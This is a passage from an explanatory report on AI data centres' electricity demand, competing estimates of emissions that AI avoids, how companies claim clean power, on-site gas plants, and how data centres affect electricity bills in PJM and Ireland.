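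Better efficiency alone seems unlikely to stop the growth in electricity use. In the IEA's high-efficiency case, demand for AI matches the central projection, but companies choose smaller models and improve them faster. Data centres then use 868 terawatt-hours in 2030 instead of 945, which is 8% less but still almost 80% more than in 2025.

### Why forecasts differ

Forecasts based on developers' plans are much higher than those based on counting servers. In Texas, large customers, mostly data centres, had asked the grid operator for 63 gigawatts by December 2024. By January 2026 the requests had passed 230 gigawatts, while the state's record demand is 85. Much of what they plan will never be built, because developers can apply for a connection long before they have the money or the chips, and some requests are speculative. Counting servers avoids this problem but relies on the industry's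 sales forecasts, which could also be wrong if investors lose patience or a new kind of AI becomes widely used.

Many of the disagreements about the present come from missing measurements, and Spencer and Singh ask technology companies to disclose more. Some fairly simple figures would settle a good deal:

- **Electricity use at each site** would replace the guesses about how busy servers are. It would also show whether the 2025 total was nearer to 448 or 485 terawatt-hours.
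- **The split between AI and other computing** would end the confusion between AI workloads and AI-focused buildings.
- **The amount of each kind of work**, such as training, video, agents and chat, would show where the electricity goes. Companies have published figures for a single text prompt, which is the part that matters least.
- **Hourly use, matched with the plants running at the time**, would narrow the gap between the Harvard and IEA estimates of American emissions.
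- **Monthly water use and its source** would tell a town whether a data centre threatens its supply.

Better data would not settle how much AI people will want in 2035. It also would not settle whether a company may count power from a distant wind farm as its own, because that is an accounting choice.

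## Whether AI saves more emissions than it causes

Avoided emissions are the difference between actual emissions and what emissions would have been without AI. Nobody can observe the latter, so every estimate of AI's climate benefit includes a guess. The best-known estimates for the 2030s range from 1.4 billion to more than 5 billion tonnes a year.

### How to estimate emissions that never happened

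An analyst first chooses a baseline, an estimate of emissions without the AI application. The analyst then measures what the application changes in one building, factory or wind farm, assumes how many others will adopt it, and subtracts the emissions that AI causes.

Suppose an office building uses 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year for heating and cooling, and software that controls these systems cuts that by 10%. If the local grid emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the software would prevent 40 tonnes of emissions a year. Across 100,000 such buildings, it would prevent 4 million tonnes a year.

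The baseline can inflate this figure. If the old controls were badly set, a technician might have saved 6% in an afternoon without AI, and the software accounts for only the other 4%. That brings the total down to 1.6 million tonnes. The baseline also includes the grid. If the grid emits half as much carbon per unit of electricity by 2035, the same electricity saving avoids only 0.8 million tonnes.

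Companies can overstate their software's energy savings by testing it where they expect it to do well and publicising only the sites where it did. Comparing this winter's bills with last winter's can also be misleading, because milder weather may have lowered them. A better test alternates between the new and old controls in the same building, or compares the building with similar ones that kept the old controls.

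The assumption about adoption often matters most and has the least evidence. If only half of the 100,000 buildings install the software, the total falls to 0.4 million tonnes, a tenth of the original estimate, even though the software saves as much electricity in each building as its maker promised.

Subtracting AI's own emissions is easy for a small control program, which uses very little electricity. It's much harder for a large general-purpose model, because the analyst has to decide how much of the training emissions to attribute to each use, and companies publish too little data to do this well. The analyst should also allow for a rebound, for example if tenants cool their offices more once cooling costs less.

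Savings could also be double counted, because the software company, the landlord and the cloud provider might each report the same 40 tonnes. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that most large companies use, they have to report avoided emissions separately and can't deduct them from their own footprint. Since 2022, the ITU has had a method for estimating how digital technology affects emissions in other sectors. But in COP31's text of the Antalya pledge, signatories recognise a need to "progressively develop common methodologies", so the sponsors evidently don't think the problem is solved.

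### The IEA's wide-adoption scenario

The IEA's *AI and climate change*, part of its 2025 report, gives the most careful of the large estimates. The agency calculates that existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if they spread widely through industry, transport and buildings. That is around 5% of energy-related emissions in that year, according to an agency figure quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

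The IEA built up its estimate from individual cases. Better control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning can save around 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5 to 10% of a vehicle's. In cement works, a better fuel mix can improve energy efficiency by more than 2%. The agency left out discoveries AI might lead to, such as a cheaper battery. It also counted only the sectors that use energy, so catching methane leaks at gas fields would add to the savings.

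The potential saving is four times the 350 million tonnes of emissions that the IEA now projects for data centres in 2035, so AI would break even if the world achieved a quarter of that saving. If data centres grew as fast as in the agency's highest case and emitted about 500 million tonnes, the break-even share would be a little over a third. The true shares are lower, because data centres also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

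The weakness of this comparison is that it sets forecast emissions against potential savings. The IEA expects the data centres to be operating in 2035, but it does not expect the wide adoption of AI that the savings depend on. It warned that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure that adoption and that the total effect could be marginal. It also said a rebound could cancel the savings, for instance if self-driving cars drew passengers away from buses and trains.

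Spencer and Singh returned to the subject in April 2026 but made no new measurement of the savings. They express the potential savings as energy, putting them at 13.5 exajoules (about 3,750 terawatt-hours) by 2035. That is about as much as Indonesia uses in a year and 3% of the world's final energy consumption. Industry accounts for 8 exajoules of the total. The agency is confident enough in its figures for data centres to include them in the *World Energy Outlook*, its main long-term forecast, but it leaves out the savings.

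Their figures on equipment help explain the caution. AI needs data, but only 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10 to 15% of its gas meters are smart meters, which send readings automatically. Just over a quarter of cars have a data connection. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle. Many utilities also earn a regulated return on the equipment they buy, so they may make more money from a new power line than from software that makes the line unnecessary.

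Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* concluded from the April report that these obstacles are slow to clear, while data centres are going up quickly. Investors have also shown limited interest. In an article for the Italian energy magazine RiEnergia, IEA analysts noted that only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups had gone to companies with an AI focus. They thought fears that AI would greatly worsen climate change were overstated, as were hopes that it would solve the problem on its own.

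Spencer and Singh also estimate how much energy demand would rise if AI made economies more productive, an effect that optimistic estimates tend to omit. People would have more money and would spend some of it on travel, larger homes and manufactured goods. In modelling by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, AI raises world output by 1.3 to 3.8% in 2035. Spencer and Singh estimate that this growth would add 6 to 19 exajoules to energy demand, compared with a little over 4 exajoules for the data centres themselves.

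Subtracting both from the 13.5 exajoules of potential savings gives a result between a net saving of about 3 exajoules and a net increase of about 10. Spencer and Singh advise against this sum because the evidence for the data centre figure is much better than for the other two. The sum also measures energy, not emissions, and extra demand met by solar farms would do little harm to the climate. But the three effects are similar enough in size that nobody can be sure whether the total is a saving or an increase.

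### Stern's three sectors and the "5 to 10%" claim

Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, reached a larger figure with his co-authors in *Green and intelligent*, a 2025 paper in the journal *npj Climate Action*. They estimated that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in three sectors:

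- **Power:** about 1.8 billion tonnes, from better management of grids and more output from solar and wind farms.
- **Food:** 0.9 to 3.0 billion tonnes, from alternatives to meat and dairy that AI helps to make better and cheaper.
- **Road transport:** 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes, mainly from cheaper electric cars and more shared travel.

They put the emissions of data centres at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. The lower figure is within the range of the IEA's projections, but the upper one is about three times the agency's highest. Even so, their lowest estimate of the emissions AI could save is twice their highest estimate of data centre emissions.

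Food accounts for 2.1 billion tonnes of the 2.2 billion tonne difference between the low and high totals, so nearly all the uncertainty is about how many people will switch from meat and dairy to alternatives. AI may well help a company find a protein that tastes like beef, but the company also needs factories, approval from regulators and customers who like the product. How much of the result to credit to AI is a matter of judgement. Stern and his co-authors accept that markets won't deliver these savings on their own and want governments to steer AI towards them.

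There is much less evidence for the estimate Google publicised with the consultancy BCG, that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. According to Particle.news' *New Report Calls Big Tech's AI Climate Claims Greenwashing*, Joshi traced it to a 2021 BCG blog post and a later report for Google that relied on consultants' experience. World emissions are around 53 billion tonnes a year, so AI would have to cut roughly 2.7 to 5.3 billion tonnes a year within four years, though most of the energy sector has barely adopted it.

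| Estimate | Yearly saving | By | What would have to happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEA | 1.4 billion tonnes | 2035 | Existing applications spread through industry, transport and buildings |
| Stern and co-authors | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes | 2035 | AI improves power, food and cars, and people change what they eat and how they travel |
| BCG and Google | About 2.7 to 5.3 billion tonnes | 2030 | Results that consultants expected from their work with clients spread worldwide |

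The IEA figure covers only carbon dioxide, while Stern and his co-authors included other greenhouse gases such as methane from cattle. That explains part of the gap between the two estimates. Most of the rest is because the IEA counted only what AI can already do.

### Joshi's review of 154 claims

Joshi's *The AI Climate Hoax*, published in February 2026, examined the evidence behind 154 claims that AI benefits the climate, from companies such as Google and Microsoft and from institutions including the IEA. He recorded what evidence each claim cited and whether it concerned generative AI or older kinds of machine learning.

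CAAD's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax* reports that only 26% of the claims, or about 40, cited published academic papers, while 36%, or about 55, cited nothing. The remaining 59 or so must have cited something in between, such as a company's own report. CAAD adds these to the claims that cited nothing to get its headline figure of 74% "unproven".

That headline goes too far. Joshi checked citations, and a claim can be true without a journal article behind it. The IEA's scenario is not an academic paper, but the agency explains its assumptions and limits in detail. The paper by Stern and his co-authors would pass Joshi's test, although nobody has measured the savings it describes. The review is good evidence that the industry is careless about proof, but it doesn't show how large the savings are.

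Joshi found no case in which consumer tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a "material, verifiable, and substantial" cut in emissions. He found that most of the claims concerned other kinds of machine learning. He calls the industry's tactics "diversionary" in e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, and compares them to oil companies advertising their modest green investments.

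Joshi has worked for renewable energy companies, and the groups that commissioned him campaign against fossil fuels or data centres, so he and his sponsors had a view before they started. Writing for one of those groups, the Green Web Foundation, Thorne explains in *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* that they wanted him to examine the common claim that AI uses a lot of power but is a net benefit to the climate. Their prior views are a reason to check how he chose the 154 claims, since a different selection would give different percentages. Those views matter less for the result on chatbots, because a company could refute it with a single well-documented example.

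Two months later, Spencer and Singh in effect answered part of the criticism. They called the case studies behind the IEA's estimate well documented but agreed that extrapolating from them to whole sectors is uncertain. So the IEA and its critics disagree less than the word "hoax" suggests. Both accept that some applications work but doubt that anyone can count on the global total.

### Wind forecasts, methane leaks and air conditioning

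Some of the clearest measurements come from **forecasting**. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model every day in February 2025. The centre said the model beat the best conventional models by up to 20% on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Better forecasts help a grid operator decide how many gas or coal plants to keep ready in case the wind drops. Spencer and Singh report that an AI model in Chile forecasts up to 15% more accurately than the previous industry standard. The grid has been able to take more wind power, and operators have had to turn wind farms down less often.

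The Chilean team measured accuracy, not emissions. Emissions very probably fell, because each extra megawatt-hour of wind usually replaces one from a fossil fuel plant, but Spencer and Singh give no figure in tonnes.

**Methane detection** comes closest to a measured fall in emissions. Methane is the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas, and large leaks show up as plumes in satellite images. *AI for operational methane emitter monitoring from space* (Vaughan et al., 2024) describes a model that scans these images for the UN's methane alert system. In six months it made 457 detections in 22 countries, and 62 of them had already led to formal notices to governments and others. Later satellite images can show whether a repair has stopped the plume, so the baseline is much less of a guess than it is for an office building. The UN Environment Programme reported in 2024 that,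 after its alerts, operators had fixed an Algerian oilfield leak that had been warming the climate as much as half a million cars.

AI now helps find far more leaks than people respond to. By Guterres's figures, only 12% of the UN's alerts had received any response. Finding more leaks would not cut emissions if operators ignored them. The Algerian repair also depended on satellites, human analysts and an oil company willing to act, so AI was only partly responsible for it.

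For **buildings and grids**, estimated savings depend heavily on what people choose to measure. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Jerry Luo and colleagues let an AI system run the cooling plant at two real sites. It used about 9% less energy than the normal controls at one and 13% less at the other. These solid results are close to the 10% in the IEA's scenario, but two sites can't represent all the world's buildings.

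A larger European scheme has a different purpose, which is to cut demand when the grid is under stress. Spencer and Singh describe AI that manages more than 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings across eight countries and can reduce demand by 2 gigawatts, or a little over a kilowatt per device. That figure measures power, and the buildings may use the same amount of energy over the day if the devices run at another time. Emissions fall if the scheme keeps a dirty power plant from starting up at the evening peak, but otherwise might not change.

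In Brazil, steelmakers use AI to predict temperatures inside blast furnaces, which lowers emissions per tonne of iron. Total emissions also depend on how much iron the steelworks produce. Emissions almost certainly fell in several of these examples, but only the methane case includes a direct observation of pollution stopping.

Shanghai Climate Week's *Artificial Intelligence for Sustainability* finds that many AI projects for sustainability reach the pilot stage quickly and then struggle to grow. It attributes this to fragmented data ownership, old infrastructure, unclear regulation and a lack of trust, and says the problem is rarely money or the model's performance.

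### Small models and large ones

The AI in these examples is mostly small and specialised. A program that runs a cooling plant, for instance, learns from that plant's sensors. Spencer and Singh say that such models typically have an energy footprint many orders of magnitude lower than that of the large generative models, which are now the main cause of growth in data centres' electricity use. Many commercial products for managing buildings still use machine learning methods that are older than ChatGPT.

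Comparing the savings from one kind of AI with the footprint of another is therefore misleading. Most of the savings in the IEA's scenario come from factory controls, route planning and thermostats, which would probably exist without large generative models.

The two kinds of AI aren't completely separate, though. Researchers have used the designs behind chatbots and image generators to improve weather models, robots and predictions of how materials behave. Scientists and grid operators also increasingly use large language models directly, to search documents or write code. A count of what chatbots have achieved directly will therefore miss some of the large models' benefit, because it will be credited to smaller models.

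Large models could matter most in scientific discovery. At an American laboratory, AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the usual method. The search took days when it might have taken years, and one candidate could need about 70% less lithium. This work has not yet reduced emissions, because a candidate still has to pass testing and reach a factory. The possible gains from such work are large, and the IEA's figure of 1,400 million tonnes doesn't include them. Joshi's finding about consumer tools is also a poor guide to these gains, because a chatbot's effect on its users' emissions shows little about what a similar model can do in a laboratory.

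### Finding more oil

The IEA's 2025 report listed oil and gas exploration and production among the uses of AI, alongside cleaner ones. Geologists use AI to interpret seismic surveys, which map rock with sound waves, and drillers use it to choose where to put a well and how fast to drill. These tools make oil cheaper to produce, so companies can profitably extract oil they would otherwise have left in the ground.

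In a rare estimate of AI's effect on oil production, Microsoft and ExxonMobil said in 2019 that Microsoft's cloud and AI technology could help raise Exxon's output in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, by as much as 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025. That would be about 18 million barrels a year. At around 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per barrel of oil, burning them would release about 7 million tonnes a year, roughly three times the emissions of a one-gigawatt data centre on the world's average power mix.

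The true effect would be smaller, because extra oil from Texas lowers the price a little and some producers elsewhere then pump less. If half of the new oil replaced other oil, the net addition would be between 3 and 4 million tonnes. The figure of 50,000 barrels was also a hope for what software could do, so it deserves the same suspicion as the hopeful figures for climate benefits.

A complete total would include such uses, but all three large estimates leave them out. A cloud company that counts the emissions a customer avoids with its AI should also count the emissions an oil company adds with it. The same tool can do both. An AI system that finds leaks at a gas field cuts methane emissions but also gives the owner more gas to sell.

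### When savings could excuse pollution

According to IANS, Stiell objected that future savings "cannot excuse rising pollution now". Joshi more harshly accused the companies of writing themselves "a blank cheque to pollute". The evidence mostly supports them because the measured savings don't depend on the pollution, a point neither of them stressed.

Using AI to forecast wind or control a cooling plant takes a tiny part of the world's computing. A company could run all its climate applications on the clean electricity it already buys and have plenty left over. The new gas power plant is for everything else, such as video, chat and office work. That work may be worth having, but the company then has to justify the gas plant by the value of that work.

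More computing would not deliver most of the known savings sooner. Another gigawatt of chips in Texas will not help a cement works that lacks sensors and trained staff. Governments could probably speed up adoption more by requiring utilities to share data, or by letting them earn a return on software.

AI can save more emissions than it causes when the upfront emissions are small. If training a forecasting model causes 1,000 tonnes of emissions and the model then helps grids avoid 10,000 tonnes a year, the savings offset the training emissions in about five weeks. Even if the estimated savings are ten times too high, this takes a year.

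The harder case is a large data centre for research that might lead to a breakthrough. Suppose a company can open a one-gigawatt site on gas now, emitting about 2.4 million tonnes a year, or wait three years for clean power. Suppose also that the research has a one-in-four chance of leading to a discovery that cuts world emissions by 20 million tonnes a year, and that starting three years earlier brings the discovery three years earlier. Starting now would then avoid an expected 15 million tonnes, which is a quarter of the 60 million that three years' worth of cuts would save. Running on gas for those three years would emit about 7 million tonnes, so starting now would be expected to lower emissions overall.

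Burning gas to power the research no longer reduces emissions overall if the company does it for ten years, which would emit about 24 million tonnes. The same is true if the chance of success is one in ten, because the expected saving drops to 6 million tonnes. If a rival laboratory would have made the same discovery just as soon, there is no saving. Schmidt's bet on AI is therefore reasonable only for computing used for such research, and the case for gas is much stronger when the plant has an enforceable closing date.

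## Whether new data centres will run on new clean power, and who will pay

A company that calls its data centre renewable usually means that it pays for clean electricity generated elsewhere. Depending on what it buys, its money may help build a new power plant or change nothing.

### Certificates, contracts and additionality

The cheapest option is to buy renewable energy certificates. A wind or solar farm receives one for every megawatt-hour it generates and can sell it separately from the electricity. The buyer can then report using a megawatt-hour of renewable power. If the farm is old and profitable, the sale only changes who can claim that power and doesn't add to the supply.

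A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract for the output of a particular plant. It does more for the climate when it helps a developer finance a new plant. Many of these agreements are "virtual": the buyer never receives the electricity, and the two parties settle the difference between the market price and an agreed price in cash. Many of the plants are on different grids from the buyer's buildings, according to GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*.

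Additionality means that the clean power comes from a plant that would not be running without the buyer. Nobody can prove this, so people often use the plant's age as a rough guide. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) describes two contrasting deals. In Iowa, Google agreed to buy 615 megawatts from a closed nuclear plant due to restart in 2029, and the restart will add to the grid's supply. In Pennsylvania, it will pay $3 billion over 20 years for power from two hydroelectric plants with a combined 670 megawatts. Those dams are older than the Second World War, so the contract mostly transfers existing clean power from other customers to Google, although the money may pay for upkeep.

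### 100% by the year, 25% by the hour

Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 megawatts, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Its owner signs a contract with a solar farm that produces 400 megawatts for six hours a day, which also comes to 2,400 megawatt-hours. Counted over a year, 100% of the data centre's electricity is solar.

But the data centre can use only 100 of the 400 megawatts during those six hours, which comes to 600 megawatt-hours. The other 1,800 megawatt-hours go to other customers, and the data centre runs on whatever else the grid has for the remaining 18 hours. Counted hour by hour, solar supplies 25% of the data centre's electricity.

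The effect on the climate depends on what the surplus replaces. If it replaces gas power at 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it avoids 720 tonnes a day. That offsets the 720 tonnes emitted by the gas plants that supply the data centre at night, so the yearly claim is fair. But if the grid already has more solar power at midday than it can use, the surplus replaces nothing. The data centre adds 720 tonnes a day, or about 260,000 tonnes a year, and its owner still reports 100% solar power. Yearly matching therefore becomes more misleading as a grid gets more solar farms.

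A battery could carry the surplus into the night. If it stored all 1,800 megawatt-hours and lost 15% of them, the solar farm would cover 89% of the data centre's use hour by hour. Hourly matching doesn't guarantee additionality, however, because an old dam or nuclear plant can run day and night:

| What the owner of the 100 MW data centre buys | Yearly claim | Hourly claim | New clean plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
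| Certificates from an old solar farm | 100% | 25% | No |
| Power from an old dam that runs all day | 100% | 100% | No |
| Power from a new 400 MW solar farm | 100% | 25% | Yes |
| The same new farm with a large battery | 100% | 89% | Yes |

Under current accounting rules, companies can match their electricity use with clean power over a whole year and across a market as large as the European Union. In October 2025 the GHG Protocol, which writes the rules, proposed that large companies match their use hour by hour, with clean power that could plausibly reach them over the grid. The proposal received nearly 1,100 responses, 62% of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports little support for hourly matching as proposed, especially among companies and industry groups.

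Some objections are about cost and paperwork, but others are about the climate. In Trellis' *What's next for GHG Protocol's electricity rule revision*, one critic worried that hourly matching within narrow regions "could actually slow the progress of decarbonization". A company might, for example, give up a wind farm that would replace coal in another region to buy a smaller amount of power nearby. Supporters answer that hourly rules would reward batteries and plants that run at night, which a clean grid will need. Some respondents also wanted to allow claims only for newer plants. In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's board asked for more work on several ways of reporting. It had hoped to publish the new standard in late 2027.

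Google said it matched all 43.6 terawatt-hours of electricity it used in 2025 with renewable energy, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. Google also measures this by the hour, and on that basis only 65% of its data centres' electricity was carbon-free, and only 13% in the Asia-Pacific region. The 65% includes clean power that local grids supply to everyone.

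That share had barely changed from 66% a year earlier. But the data centres' electricity use grew by 38% to 42 terawatt-hours, so the part without a clean source rose from about 10 terawatt-hours to about 15. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports Google's estimate that its total emissions would have been five times larger without its clean energy contracts and investments in efficiency. That may be true, but the company's electricity use is still growing faster than its clean energy purchases.

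### What the technology companies are buying

Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed 49% of the 55.9 gigawatts of clean power deals that companies announced worldwide in 2025, according to BloombergNEF's *Corporate Clean Energy Buying Fell in 2025* (2026). The worldwide total fell by about 10%, the first drop in nearly a decade. In the United States, deals reached a record 29.5 gigawatts, but the number of companies buying halved to 33. Rising project costs and uncertain policy deterred smaller buyers, so some of the technology companies' deals may be replacing purchases that other companies would have made.

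S&P Global's *Solar power purchase contracts dominate first half of 2026* (2026) reports that American buyers, including utilities, signed contracts for another 28.1 gigawatts in the first half of 2026. Solar farms without batteries made up a little over 10 gigawatts and nuclear plants about 7.5. At typical output, though, the nuclear plants would generate more electricity, nearly 60 terawatt-hours a year compared with about 22 from the solar farms.

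Much of the nuclear power either comes from old plants or is years away. By the end of 2025, data centre operators had conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of small reactors, up from 25 a year earlier, but Spencer and Singh expect the first around 2030. One lawyer who works on such projects told S&P Global that lead times are 10 to 15 years. Most new clean power for the next few years will therefore have to come from solar and wind farms, with batteries for the night.

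Batteries at solar projects are still too small to keep a data centre running around the clock. Google has agreed to buy all the power from the first two phases of Steel River, a project in Arkansas that will eventually have 2.5 gigawatts of solar panels and 2.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries. With six hours of full sun a day, the panels could generate as much electricity in a year as a 625-megawatt data centre uses. But the data centre would need more than 11 gigawatt-hours of stored power to run for the other 18 hours of each day, about four times what the batteries will hold.

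Google is putting a data centre in Texas beside more than a gigawatt of its own wind, solar and storage, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%*. This comes close to what Stiell asked for, because new clean power is being added along with the new demand.

### Gas plants at data centres

Many other developers are building gas plants on site. By October 2026 they had announced more than 100 in the United States, totalling over 115 gigawatts, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). That is more than twice California's peak demand. The figures come from Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. Its founder, Thomas, wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026) that the capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June and that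 Anthropic had become one of the largest buyers of such power.

Other trackers give very different totals. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, by Martos for the research group Global Energy Monitor, put the total at 189 gigawatts in August, while the IEA had found 47 gigawatts in the spring. Different dates and definitions probably explain much of the gap. The counts of what developers are already building are much closer.

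| Tracker | All projects | Under construction | Operating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleanview, October 2026 | Over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, August 2026 | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | Not in this count |
| IEA, spring 2026 | 47 GW | About a fifth of projects had at least begun clearing land | No separate figure |

Developers use on-site power mainly because they would have to wait for a grid connection. Planners first have to study which lines and transformers the new site would need. On-site power usually costs more, and developers pay the difference to open sooner.

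Gas power may not be much quicker for everyone, because gas turbines are scarce too. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and some developers have turned to piston engines, truck-mounted generators and turbines designed for aircraft. Permits also take time. Elon Musk's company xAI ran some turbines at its Memphis site without permits, which led to legal battles that continue.

To supply an off-grid site reliably, a developer also has to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the site needs, because its demand fluctuates. The IEA found that the power an AI data centre draws can repeatedly swing by more than half of the centre's capacity within a second. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030, far less than developers have announced.

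The evidence supports Stiell's criticism of power plants that bypass the grid, which would probably raise emissions in most of the United States. The large data centres in the Harvard study, which mostly use grid electricity, caused about 0.31 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, based on figures in Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026). A reasonable guess for on-site plants is 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, because few will use the most efficient turbines, which generate extra power from waste heat. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre running at 70% load would emit about 3.1 million tonnes a year, compared with 1.9 million on the average grid.

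The grid average may understate the emissions from a data centre that connects to the grid, because the extra demand may cause gas plants to run more. If efficient gas plants supplied all of the extra power, the site would cause about 2.5 million tonnes of emissions. In a region that relies on coal, the on-site plant could be the cleaner choice. But new wind and solar farms can make grid power cleaner over the years without reducing the emissions of an on-site gas plant.

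If developers finish everything now under construction, on-site plants will have a capacity of 20.7 gigawatts. Assuming 50% spare capacity and a 70% load, they would emit roughly 40 million tonnes a year, about three-quarters of what the IEA's figures imply for all American data centres in 2024.

If a data centre burns gas on site and never connects to the grid, other customers don't have to pay for its power lines or backup plants, although its demand for gas and turbines may raise those prices for everyone. Stiell wanted to protect both household bills and the climate, but a developer using on-site gas can protect bills while harming the climate.

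### How data centres raised bills on the US mid-Atlantic grid

The clearest evidence on bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and Washington, DC. Besides paying for electricity, PJM's customers pay power plants to be available when demand is highest. PJM buys this "capacity" at auction, normally three years ahead, and pays every successful plant the price bid by the most expensive one it needs.

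A fairly small increase in demand can therefore cost everyone a lot. Suppose a grid needs 100,000 megawatts of capacity and can get it for $30 per megawatt a day, or $3 million a day in total. Data centres then add 5,000 megawatts of demand, and the owners of the last plants needed to supply them ask for $270 per megawatt. Every plant's owner now receives that price, so the existing customers' bill rises from $3 million to $27 million a day, even though they use no more power.

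PJM's prices rose by about that much. They went from $28.92 in the auction for 2024/25 to $269.92 in the auction for the next year, and have since stayed between $325 and $334, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). A temporary cap prevented higher prices in the last three auctions. Utility Dive reported that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in the first two.

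Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, calculated that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest capacity auction, and for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Spread over four years and the region's 66 million residents, $29.4 billion is about $110 per person a year, though businesses pay a large part of it. The total includes the cost of capacity for data centres that are only forecast. If developers cancel them, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

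Capacity is only part of the cost of electricity. PJM's total wholesale costs had risen by 46% to $56.7 billion by August 2026, and the monitor attributed 9% of the total to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Even if all of that 9%, about $5 billion, was new, it would explain less than a third of the increase.

Some analysts blame PJM more than the data centres. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air* that the way PJM designs its auction and models supply and demand is the main reason bills in the region have risen by about 20%. They put the cost of its modelling errors at $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes its capacity shortage to a surge in data centre demand and to supply chain problems.

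These explanations are compatible. A badly designed auction does little damage while demand is flat and there are plenty of power plants, but it can become very expensive when demand jumps. Better rules would have reduced the cost of meeting the data centres' demand, but PJM would have had to buy much less capacity without the data centres.

Power lines are another shared cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states were passing on to customers more than $4 billion in costs for data-centre connections approved in a single year. Under the usual rules, a utility adds the cost of such projects to the network charges that all its customers pay.

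### Ireland's disputed €360

Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, the highest share in Europe. A lack of grid capacity led to a moratorium on new connections in Dublin in 2020, according to *Potential impact of the Large Energy User Connection Policy* (Bonserio and Daly, 2026).

Fearon (2026), in *The Cost of Data Centres*, estimated that data centres cost the average Irish household an extra €360 between 2015 and 2023, or €40 a year. Fearon used hourly records to model what the electricity price would have been without the data centres' demand. Ireland uses its cheapest power plants first, and the last one needed sets the price for all of them. Demand from data centres meant that the market needed expensive gas plants more often.

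The campaign groups Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth Ireland commissioned the study. The mechanism is sound, but the figure assumes that nothing else would have been different without data centres. Developers might have built fewer wind farms, and other customers would have had to pay a larger share of the grid's fixed costs. Projections are even less certain. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Data centres have drained €715 million from the Irish economy* (2026) gives a range of €295 to €644 in further costs per household by 2034.

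The chair of Ireland's energy regulator, Fergal Mulligan, disagrees with the campaigners. He told a parliamentary committee that households were not bearing a "disproportionate brunt" and that data centres paid their fair share of network charges, according to the Irish Examiner's *Customer energy bills are not bearing a 'disproportionate brunt' from data centres*. This doesn't contradict Fearon's result, because a data centre can pay its full share of network charges and still raise the wholesale price that everyone pays for electricity.

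### When data centres lower bills

A grid's lines and substations cost about the same no matter how much electricity they carry. Suppose they cost $1 billion a year and customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid. If a data centre uses another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the grid has room for it, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. But if the grid needs upgrades costing $300 million a year and all customers share that cost, the charge rises to 10.8 cents.

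Both outcomes occur in practice. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less over the previous five years in American states where demand grew. Spencer and Singh also conclude that growing demand doesn't necessarily raise prices. A data centre is in some ways an ideal customer, because it uses power plants and power lines day and night.

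The benefit depends on spare capacity, which PJM and Ireland lack. It also depends on the data centre being built and using the power its developer requested. Developers often ask for a larger connection than they need at first and install their computers over several years, so a utility may build lines long before anyone uses them fully.

### Tariffs, promises and switching off

**Special tariffs** are meant to protect other customers from that risk. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved one that requires new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Developers' requests to the local utility, AEP Ohio, then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. The drop is good evidence that the tariff discourages speculative requests, which may save customers from paying for power lines to data centres that never open. It is too early to tell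 how much the tariff lowers bills.

A tariff can also pay for new clean power. In 2025, Nevada regulators approved one proposed by Google, under which the utility buys 115 megawatts from a new geothermal plant and resells it to Google. Google covers the cost of an expensive new technology, and the plant is on the same grid as its data centres.

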